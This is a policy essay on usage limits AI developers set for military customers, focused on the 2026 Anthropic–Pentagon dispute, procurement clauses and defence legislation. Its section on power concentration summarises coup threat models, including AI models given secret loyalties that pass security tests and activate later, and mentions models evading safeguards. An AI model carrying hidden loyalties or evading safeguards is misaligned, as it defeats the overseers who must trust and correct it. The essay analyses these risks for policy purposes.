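If a developer forbids a use only because its model is unreliable, it should permit the use once the model is reliable enough. Amodei accepted this in principle, since he wrote only that the models were not reliable enough "today". A developer that keeps the ban after its model passes a fair test should publicly give a different reason for it.

General progress in AI would not be enough evidence, because a model can write excellent software and still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier in smoke. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford offers a more relevant standard, that a "military-grade" system should reliably carry out a commander's intent and respect the chain of command in contested conditions. He also worries that adversaries could sabotage current models.

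Take Michael's scenario of a drone swarm attacking a base at night. Before dropping its objection to this use, a developer could ask for four kinds of evidence:

- **A fair comparison.** The model, trained crews and the existing automatic defences face the same simulated attacks, some with friendly aircraft or a medical helicopter nearby.
- **Active opposition.** A separate team tries to jam, deceive and hack the system, and wins if it makes the system fire at the wrong target or hold its fire.
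- **A record under supervision.** For some months the model recommends shots and people decide whether to take them, so that reviewers can work out who was right when they disagreed.
- **Control.** The system stops when the commander orders it to, including when the connection is poor.

Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the military will accept at most one wrongful shot in 1,000 engagements. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. For 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Simulation can supply that many trials, but only live exercises can show whether the simulation is realistic.

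Even this calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It assumes that real attacks will resemble the tests, although an enemy will look for a situation the testers missed. It also treats errors as independent, but a thousand copies of one model might make the same strange mistake in the same minute, which two human crews are unlikely to do. The testers should therefore report the worst failure they could provoke as well as the average, and repeat the tests for each new version.

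A developer could publish its threshold for passing before testing starts, which would make it harder to change afterwards. The Pentagon should also commit to a threshold in advance, since it has an interest in declaring a weapon ready. Outside testers with security clearances could report to both. Passing would justify using the tested version for base defence, but would not settle whether it should be used to hunt for people in a city.

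### The check that reluctant people provide

The last argument for limits gets stronger as models improve. A leader who wants to use force unlawfully against their own country needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that obeys every order could replace those people. A developer that supplies such AI therefore helps remove a check on power that the law alone may not provide.

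*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. People who run an AI project could give its models secret loyalties to themselves, which would pass security tests and take effect later. A few insiders could keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

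South Korea offers a recent example of the human check. When the president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought adds that large bureaucracies slow leaders down even without open refusal, because thousands of people have to carry out a policy. Replacing those people with software could remove this friction as well as the chance of refusal.

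Civilian officials provide a similar check. Goodwin and Salem (2026) recall in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that a career official's disclosure about withheld military aid to Ukraine led to President Trump's first impeachment. An official who helps run a surveillance programme can notice that something is wrong and tell Congress. If a model does the official's work, there may be nobody in the office who knows enough to report the problem.

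The same concern applies between countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons could allow similar disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. A government that stops keeping people in charge of its own weapons has a harder time making that demand.

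One objection is that this danger lies in the future, while the Pentagon's needs are immediate. No current contract puts a language model in control of an army, and Parnell said the Pentagon did not want AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. This is a reasonable argument against refusing all military work now, but a weaker one against a red line on fully autonomous weapons, because a developer gives up little today by forbidding something its customer says it does not want. The Pentagon would answer that it may need such weapons later, but the risk to democracy would also be greatest then.

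Reluctant people are also an unreliable check. Soldiers have refused lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, and armies have carried out many coups. A system that strictly followed the law might behave better than a frightened conscript. Forethought is interested in "law-following AI", which is trained to respect the law as well as its user's instructions, but notes that researchers still have to work out which laws it should follow and how it should judge an order that may be unlawful. If such a system mistakenly refused a lawful order during an attack, it would do what Michael fears.

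A contract would also do little to stop a coup, because a usage policy will not deter someone willing to overthrow the constitution. Safeguards inside the system would be more useful, such as requiring several officials to authorise force, limiting how many autonomous weapons one person can command, or preventing the weapons from operating within the country. Forethought suggests measures like these for government policy. A developer could make them a condition of supplying the model, but it would have to trust the agency not to remove them afterwards.

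The most direct objection to private limits is that developers can also become too powerful. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, a company building it is creating a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. Wiblin, who summarises the argument, replies that a government with this fear would regulate the whole industry instead of punishing one company over contract terms. That is a good response to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but the fear remains, and the danger of secret loyalties supports it.

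A developer that wants its military models to refuse some orders should therefore make it hard for itself to exploit those refusals. It could publish the rules for refusing, let cleared outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties, and give up any power to change a model's behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the right kind of rule, a ban on helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. But the ban may not apply to the company's military models, where it would matter most.

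## What do these demands do to a developer's independence?

A developer is independent of a security agency if it can refuse the agency's demands and still pay its bills, rent computers and keep its other customers. Anthropic managed this in 2026, helped by a court order that blocked the measures most likely to ruin it.

Independence can serve good or bad ends, because a developer that can afford to turn down mass surveillance work can also turn down missile defence. A government therefore has a legitimate reason to avoid relying on a company that doesn't need its business.

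### Customers, clouds and clearances

Government agencies provide less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). By contrast, SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. Even if xAI's managers shared Anthropic's objections, a fight over the Grok models could endanger the rest of SpaceX's government work.

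The 1 percent figure leaves out private companies that use Claude and also sell to the Pentagon. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed in the D.C. Circuit, explains that contractors use Claude to write code and test security, and often cannot tell afterwards which lines came from it. The exclusion covers both what a contractor delivers to the Pentagon and anything it uses to perform the contract. Some companies expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. A business that cannot easily separate its military and civilian work may find it simplest to drop Claude everywhere.

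Cloud providers are a more dangerous point of pressure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. All three supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Hegseth's February post barred military suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the post would have cut Anthropic off from most of the computers it needs. TechNet's members could not tell whether a cloud platform was still allowed to host Claude, even for customers with no government connection.

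The government later conceded that no statute supported that part of the order. If a statute had supported it, Anthropic might not have survived its refusal, however little it earned from the Pentagon.

Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to protect it. In one quarter in early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business. But a partner with that much to lose could press Anthropic to settle.

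Anthropic's long-term costs leave it exposed if many customers lose confidence at once. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from charges for usage (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Anthropic could easily do without the Pentagon's money, but not if the Pentagon also frightened away a large share of its private customers.

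Security clearances can weaken or strengthen a developer's position. Only the government can grant them, so a company that has spent 18 months getting one, as Anthropic did, has something to lose. But a clearance makes its holder hard to replace while few rivals are ready for classified work. Anthropic had that advantage in February 2026 and lost much of it as the Pentagon brought in other suppliers.

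### Can investors force a developer to give in?

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, under a structure that gives new shareholders little power over its policies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects a majority of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Strategic business partners, who probably include Amazon and Google, mainly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

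Under Anthropic's structure, shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's business back could not vote the founders out. It would also protect the founders if they decided to accept any lawful use, unless the trust's directors objected. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### What the refusal cost

The clearest loss in the court record is fairly small. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, also ordered Anthropic to stop work. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with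 concerns, and investors raised the same ones.

Anthropic told the court that the full measures would do much more damage, costing it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. It made this forecast while seeking an injunction, so it had reason to emphasise the danger. But a loss on that scale was plausible because Hegseth's order reached far beyond the Pentagon.

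Revenue then grew rapidly, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which included the ban, to $11.6 billion in the second (Rijo) and $16.8 billion in the third (Mowshowitz). By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to stronger rivals and disappointing Claude releases.

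These figures are good evidence that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have survived everything the government tried. Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The D.C. Circuit left the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work in force, so customers outside that work mostly had no legal reason to leave. Nobody can know how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

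According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic still warns investors in its S-1 filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list risks generously in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that many customers have done so.

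Refusal may also have won Anthropic some business. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provoked boycotts of ChatGPT, and some of the boycotters presumably switched to Claude. No published figures distinguish them from customers who chose Claude because they preferred it as a model.

Few developers could safely refuse as Anthropic did. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A start-up with one large government customer and enough cash for a year might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms, even if it objected just as strongly.

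### The agencies that still wanted Mythos

The government also depended on Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, about five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic extended access to government partners and put substantial resources into securing critical software without charging national security customers.

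Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for what Anthropic described as "productive and constructive" talks about working together. The court cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just excluded Anthropic as a security risk. TechNet's brief cites a CNBC report that Trump thought a deal for Pentagon use was "possible".

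Officials' interest in using Mythos to find software flaws is strong evidence that a developer can keep some bargaining power after a ban if its model does something that agencies cannot easily get elsewhere. Those officials could still distrust Claude in combat without contradicting themselves.

That power had limits. The government kept defending the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September, five months after the White House talks. Anthropic also did not make access to Mythos conditional on an end to the dispute, so agencies could get it without conceding anything on military terms. Such a condition would have put pressure on the Pentagon, but it would also have left software unprotected and made the company look like the unreliable supplier that officials described.

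Highly capable models also attract more government control. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Whatever the reason for the restrictions, which the department later lifted, they took two of the company's most advanced products off the market. A developer can therefore be vulnerable to the state as a regulator even if it earns nothing from an agency.

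### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

Employees can make it harder for a developer to agree to a demand. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse.

The joint letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed in February 2026 did not keep the companies united, since OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline.

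Google staff tried again in April to stop a classified military deal. About 600 had signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and around a thousand had signed by early May, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

The smaller number of signatures is only part of the explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest, which made organising harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

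These accounts come from critics of the agreement, and Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But they fit the difference in the number of signatures, since employees who might have signed in 2018 may have been more afraid for their jobs in 2026, or may never have seen the letter.

Google's managers also faced a different choice than in 2018, when they could drop one contract and lose little else. By April 2026, they had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Refusing had become riskier, and managers could argue that it would achieve less because others had already signed.

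OpenAI's experience suggests that staff pressure can still change a contract when customers join in. Its February deal led to employee dissent, at least one senior resignation and the ChatGPT boycotts. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company obtained the extra wording on surveillance. The employees' influence cannot be separated from the customers', but Google faced less public anger and made no comparable change.

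### Does punishment deter other suppliers?

TechNet and the other associations argued that companies sell to the government because procurement has stable rules and legal ways to settle disputes. They warned that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a supply chain designation, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. If companies stopped selling to it, the government would lose access to commercial technology, which Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to prefer.

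Little of this has happened among the largest suppliers. Nine days after the associations filed their brief on 22 April, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. None of them seems to have decided that Anthropic's treatment made military work too risky.

Punishment could also persuade suppliers to stay and stop refusing. The evidence for this is better, since all eight companies accepted some version of lawful-use terms. Google's defenders could cite the legal and business risks of refusing, which were much easier to imagine after Anthropic's experience. But Google had already dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025, so it might have accepted the terms without any threat.

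In March, three days after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced additional limits on the surveillance of Americans and was not punished for asking for them. This is evidence that government pressure does not simply deter developers from seeking limits. A supplier may still be able to negotiate if it first accepts the government's general principle and raises its objections quietly. It would keep some influence that way, but companies would also learn to avoid public disagreement.

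The designation may also have discouraged people from speaking. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that it threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Their brief is evidence that they were worried, but weaker evidence that anyone stayed silent, because they were predicting an effect on others and were speaking out themselves.

Smaller companies are harder to assess. A start-up that decides not to bid for a Pentagon contract, or drops a clause before negotiations begin, leaves no public record. The risk also extends to companies that build on other firms' models. After seeing contractors rush to remove Claude, they may prefer a developer that is unlikely to quarrel with the government, even if they agree with Anthropic's limits.

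David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that interventions like the June export restrictions have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6 that month, but because the government asked it to rather than because the restrictions deterred it.

### How a government can reduce its dependence

An agency will usually tolerate a developer's restriction as long as the restriction hinders it less than switching to the next best model would. A government can therefore weaken a developer's bargaining power by making it easier for agencies to switch. It can also try to gain control of the developer.

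| Option | What the agency gains | Effect on a developer's bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | It can move work when one supplier refuses | Falls sharply, unless the model is clearly better or the other vendors refuse too |
| Open-weight models | It can keep, run and retrain a model without permission | Nearly disappears for the model's own developer; falls for developers of closed models |
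| A model of its own | It controls training, refusals and updates | Disappears for work the state's model can do well |
| An equity stake | Votes or vetoes, depending on the terms | Falls if the state gains a say over usage policy |

Using several vendors is the simplest option and the one the Pentagon has pursued furthest. No company has to abandon its principles, because an agency can send each task to a supplier willing to do it. But the eight companies on the list are not equal substitutes. Some mainly rent out computing power, and moving work between models takes months.

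A developer that publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, gives up most of its practical power to refuse state demands. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, so an agency could install it on a classified network, train away its refusals and keep using it indefinitely. The developer can still set licence terms and withhold its next model. The Pentagon's suppliers include Reflection, a start-up that set out to build open-weight models.

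The effect on other developers depends on how good the open models are. If an open model translates intercepted messages nearly as well as Claude, an agency has little reason to accept Anthropic's conditions on translation. If Claude is much better at finding software flaws, Anthropic keeps its bargaining power over that work. Open weights also have a drawback for the state, because foreign armies can download the same model.

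A government could avoid developers altogether by building its own model, but this would be very expensive. Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 45 times the maximum value of its two-year Pentagon agreement. A state would not have to match that spending, because much of it went on serving customers, but it would also need scarce researchers and a steady supply of new models. Adapting an open-weight model to military work would be much cheaper.

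Even a mediocre model of its own could help a state negotiate with AI suppliers. An agency could use the model for routine work and emergencies, so a supplier could no longer assume that a refusal would leave the agency with nothing. The state would also have to supply its own safeguards, and no outside company would be in a position to object.

The effect of an equity stake depends on the rights that come with it. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of Intel, without a board seat. A similar stake in Anthropic would give the government little say while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes. A "golden share", which lets its holder veto particular decisions, would be much more powerful. The government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese rival. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government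 veto changes to the developer's usage policy or sales to foreign governments.

A government stake in the company would also give the government a reason not to damage it, because a ban would reduce the value of the government's shares. But foreign customers might doubt that a developer partly owned by the US government could refuse American intelligence agencies anything. The developer could then lose some of the private revenue that helped it afford to refuse.

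## Should legislation and procurement rules set the limits instead?

The Pentagon and its critics agree that the law should decide what a security agency may do with AI, but Hegseth means current law, while Amodei wants Congress to update the surveillance statutes.

Both are right that a contract is a weak substitute for a statute. A contract binds only one supplier, so an agency that accepts a ban in one agreement can do the banned work with another company's model. The parties can also rewrite a contract in private, as Anthropic and the Pentagon were trying to do before their dispute became public. And contracts expire, in Anthropic's case after two years. A statute covers every model an agency uses, including any it builds itself, and Congress has to vote in public to change it.

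Procurement rules apply to many suppliers at once, but the executive branch writes them and can change them without Congress. Hegseth imposed his any-lawful-use policy this way, by memorandum, in January 2026. Two months later, a civilian agency tried something similar but asked for comments first.

### The General Services Administration's two drafts

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the federal government buys goods and services. On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the GSA published a draft clause on AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It issued a heavily revised version on 17 June. The comparison below draws on two law firms' analyses: *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract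 Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Irrevocable, "for any lawful Government purpose" | Only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Features covered | The AI system | Commercially available features needed for the contract |
| Refusals | The system may not refuse because of a supplier's discretionary policies | No such rule |
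| Political neutrality | Contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractors must ensure it |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors "maximize" their use of American models |
| Changes for one order | The two sides can agree them | The government's contracting officer must authorise them |

The March draft went further than an ordinary any-lawful-use term. OpenAI's published extract leaves open whether a developer's classifiers may block a lawful request. The draft would have settled that question in the government's favor, because a classifier that enforces a developer's own rules is applying a discretionary policy.

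Industry objected to the unlimited licence, the ban on foreign components, the draft's broad scope and GSA's informal way of making the rule. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, postponed the clause and then removed both the licence and the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues credit the comments for the changes. Suppliers thus got rid of the phrase that Anthropic had failed to remove through negotiation, and none of them had to confront the government alone. The comparison is limited because GSA was not buying models for use in war.

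Because this licence refers to commercially available features, an agency could not use it to demand a special model trained to refuse less, although the agency could still negotiate for one.

### What the revised clause leaves open

The June clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms in a contractor's policies and commercial agreements. Suppose an immigration agency places an order for a system, and the order states that its purpose is to analyse purchased location records. The clause licenses the government to use the model for the order's purposes, so the agency could argue that the clause overrides the developer's ban on tracking people without their consent. A developer selling directly to the agency could decline the order, but once it signed, it might not be able to rely on its usage policy.

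A contractor that builds on someone else's model would have a harder time, because it cannot rewrite the developer's terms. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, asked GSA to limit the override to the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. It also asked GSA to protect contractors whose model provider refuses to change its standard terms.

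The neutrality rule might bring back some of the pressure against refusals. It requires models to be truthful and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogma". The government can test them without warning on undisclosed benchmarks, and can end the contract if the supplier fails to fix a problem after written notice. A tester might well treat a refusal to help with a politically contested task as bias. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to check how their models handle sensitive questions and to record refusals.

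The clause would also restrict human access to government data. This would sensibly protect confidential files, but it would make it harder for a developer's staff to read conversations to look for misuse. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that most contractors cannot stop a commercial model provider from conducting such reviews.

Comments closed on 3 August. GSA was expected to add the clause to existing contracts in a mass update called Refresh 32, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. The clause would apply to contracts that GSA administers, so it would not cover the Pentagon's own agreements for classified networks.

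Even if finalized, the clause would mainly list what suppliers owe the government. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA asked commenters five questions, about scope, data ownership, suppliers' roles, passing duties to subcontractors, and foreign control. It did not ask what agencies should be allowed to do with a model. The companies that responded had their own intellectual property and liability to protect, while people whom an agency might track had no comparable lobby.

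### What Congress has already enacted

Congress legislates on military AI mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the acts already in force mostly require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it is doing.

The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and state the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it is expected to last. But the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

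The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. By then, developers will have replaced today's models several times. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, so a model that helps a small team choose targets might be exempt from the mandatory assessment, even though its errors could be far more serious than those of a widely used office assistant.

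None of these provisions forbids the uses that Anthropic refused to license, but they give Congress a chance to object, which it would not have if it learned about a waiver from the press.

### What the 2027 defence bill would change on weapons

The House and Senate have separate texts for fiscal 2027. The House text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The House text leaves most other details to the Pentagon.

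The Senate version is much more specific. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer remove those rules by itself. That protection matters more since June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The section would require reviews before development and before deployment, with each approval valid for three years. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a central store of reports on failures and near misses.

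It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or to use lethal autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second ban keeps the directive's flexible wording, but the surrounding rules make it more specific. For example, operators must be able to intervene or stop an attack, though only to the extent practicable and "when appropriate given system design".

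The section also exempts supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" by striking objects such as missiles and drones. This exemption would cover Michael's drone-swarm and missile scenarios, provided an operator supervises the defence. Congress can write a single exception like this for all suppliers, so no officer would need to ask a company for permission.

Other parts are weaker. The section may not be read to prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a "national security crisis", a conflict or a war, when the temptation to skip a review is greatest. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

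### What it would change on surveillance

The Senate text at first looks stronger than OpenAI's contract. It bars using AI to monitor, track or profile people believed to be in the United States, or to query or analyse information about them, "regardless of the origin of the data used". This wording covers foreign students and single queries, which OpenAI's contract may not cover.

But the ban covers only what the Constitution does not permit, and it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". If Amodei is right about existing law, the Senate text would allow the army security office to search its purchased location records. OpenAI's March wording, assuming the Pentagon signed it, would do more to prevent such a search.

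Another clause limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. On the more natural reading, the surveillance ban would therefore not apply to an office that only watches people, though a court might decide that a prohibition is not a "requirement" and so falls outside this limit.

Liang reports that the committee mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that other Democratic proposals had more specific protections against domestic surveillance. The committee's choice is some evidence that Congress is less willing to restrict surveillance than to regulate weapons, though the drafters may have chosen the text most likely to win Republican votes.

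### Suppliers in the defence bill

The Senate bill would also make the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer. It requires competition for AI contracts, favours technology that works with several suppliers, and calls for protections that let the government move its data and applications between them. It would expand the range of models on GenAI.mil. These rules would help the Pentagon replace a developer that refused to allow a use, and might make it less inclined to punish that developer.

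The bill would restrict purchases from technology providers that disclose security flaws to countries of concern, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver. Such disclosure resembles the hidden foreign threat that Judge Lin thought Congress had in mind when it wrote the earlier supply chain law. Neither this restriction nor the competition rules would stop the Pentagon from using the broader statute, section 4713, against another developer that openly refuses a contract term.

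The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before in protest at the war with Iran. The bill appears not to have become law since. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that business groups were still lobbying both armed services committees in October. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the related spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the measure by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The final text could differ greatly from both versions.

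### Measures that watch the developers

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report who can access their models' weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw in a model. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

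The bill is only a proposal, but the idea could become law through the Senate defence bill, which already contains a section with a very similar title. It would address some of the Pentagon's worries about trusting a developer's model but do little about a developer's worries about the Pentagon, because only the developer would have to report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also focuses on companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step limits what an agency may do with a model.

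Senator Elizabeth Warren instead wrote to the Pentagon on 6 July. She asked about the contracts, and whether the department buys bulk commercial data, uses AI to analyse data about Americans, or uses AI to help select people for surveillance. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. Congress would need this information to write a better surveillance clause. But one senator's letter cannot compel a reply, and Warren complained that the Pentagon had already failed to answer similar questions in March.

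### The European exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is broad, but it does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The reasons given in its preamble are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

A developer that sells the same model to businesses must still follow the Act for those sales. A European intelligence agency can use the model for national security outside the Act, subject to its own country's laws. The Act does cover police work, so it restricts some police uses of AI that an intelligence service could carry out under national law alone. It therefore matters who decides that a task counts as national security.

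### Are legislators too slow?

The usual objection to waiting for legislation is that Congress cannot keep up with AI or does not want to. The events of 2026 partly support this. The Senate committee approved a detailed text on autonomous weapons less than four months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, so drafting was not the main obstacle. The delay came afterwards, and much of it was unrelated to AI. The causes included the fight over Iran and House leaders' plan to attach a disputed voter identification measure to the defence bill. Lee reports that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he received that measure.

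Detailed statutes can also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. This would suit limits that exist because models are unreliable, but it would suit surveillance rules less well, because better models make those protections more necessary and a deadlocked Congress could let them expire.

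Because legislation is slow, developers have a reason to keep their own limits in the meantime, but those limits may also make Congress slower. If voters believe that a company's red lines prevent mass surveillance, legislators face less pressure to forbid it. If the company then drops its red lines or loses the contract to a rival, the public is protected by neither company policy nor law.

This is a danger when limits are secret. Anthropic's two bans were in its Pentagon terms from the start, but the wave of Senate bills came only after the dispute became public. Liang attributes the bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, citing both Hegseth's memorandum and the treatment of Anthropic. The refusal was therefore probably only one cause, but it seems to have increased the pressure on Congress. A developer that keeps its limits in a secret contract is more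 likely to reduce that pressure.
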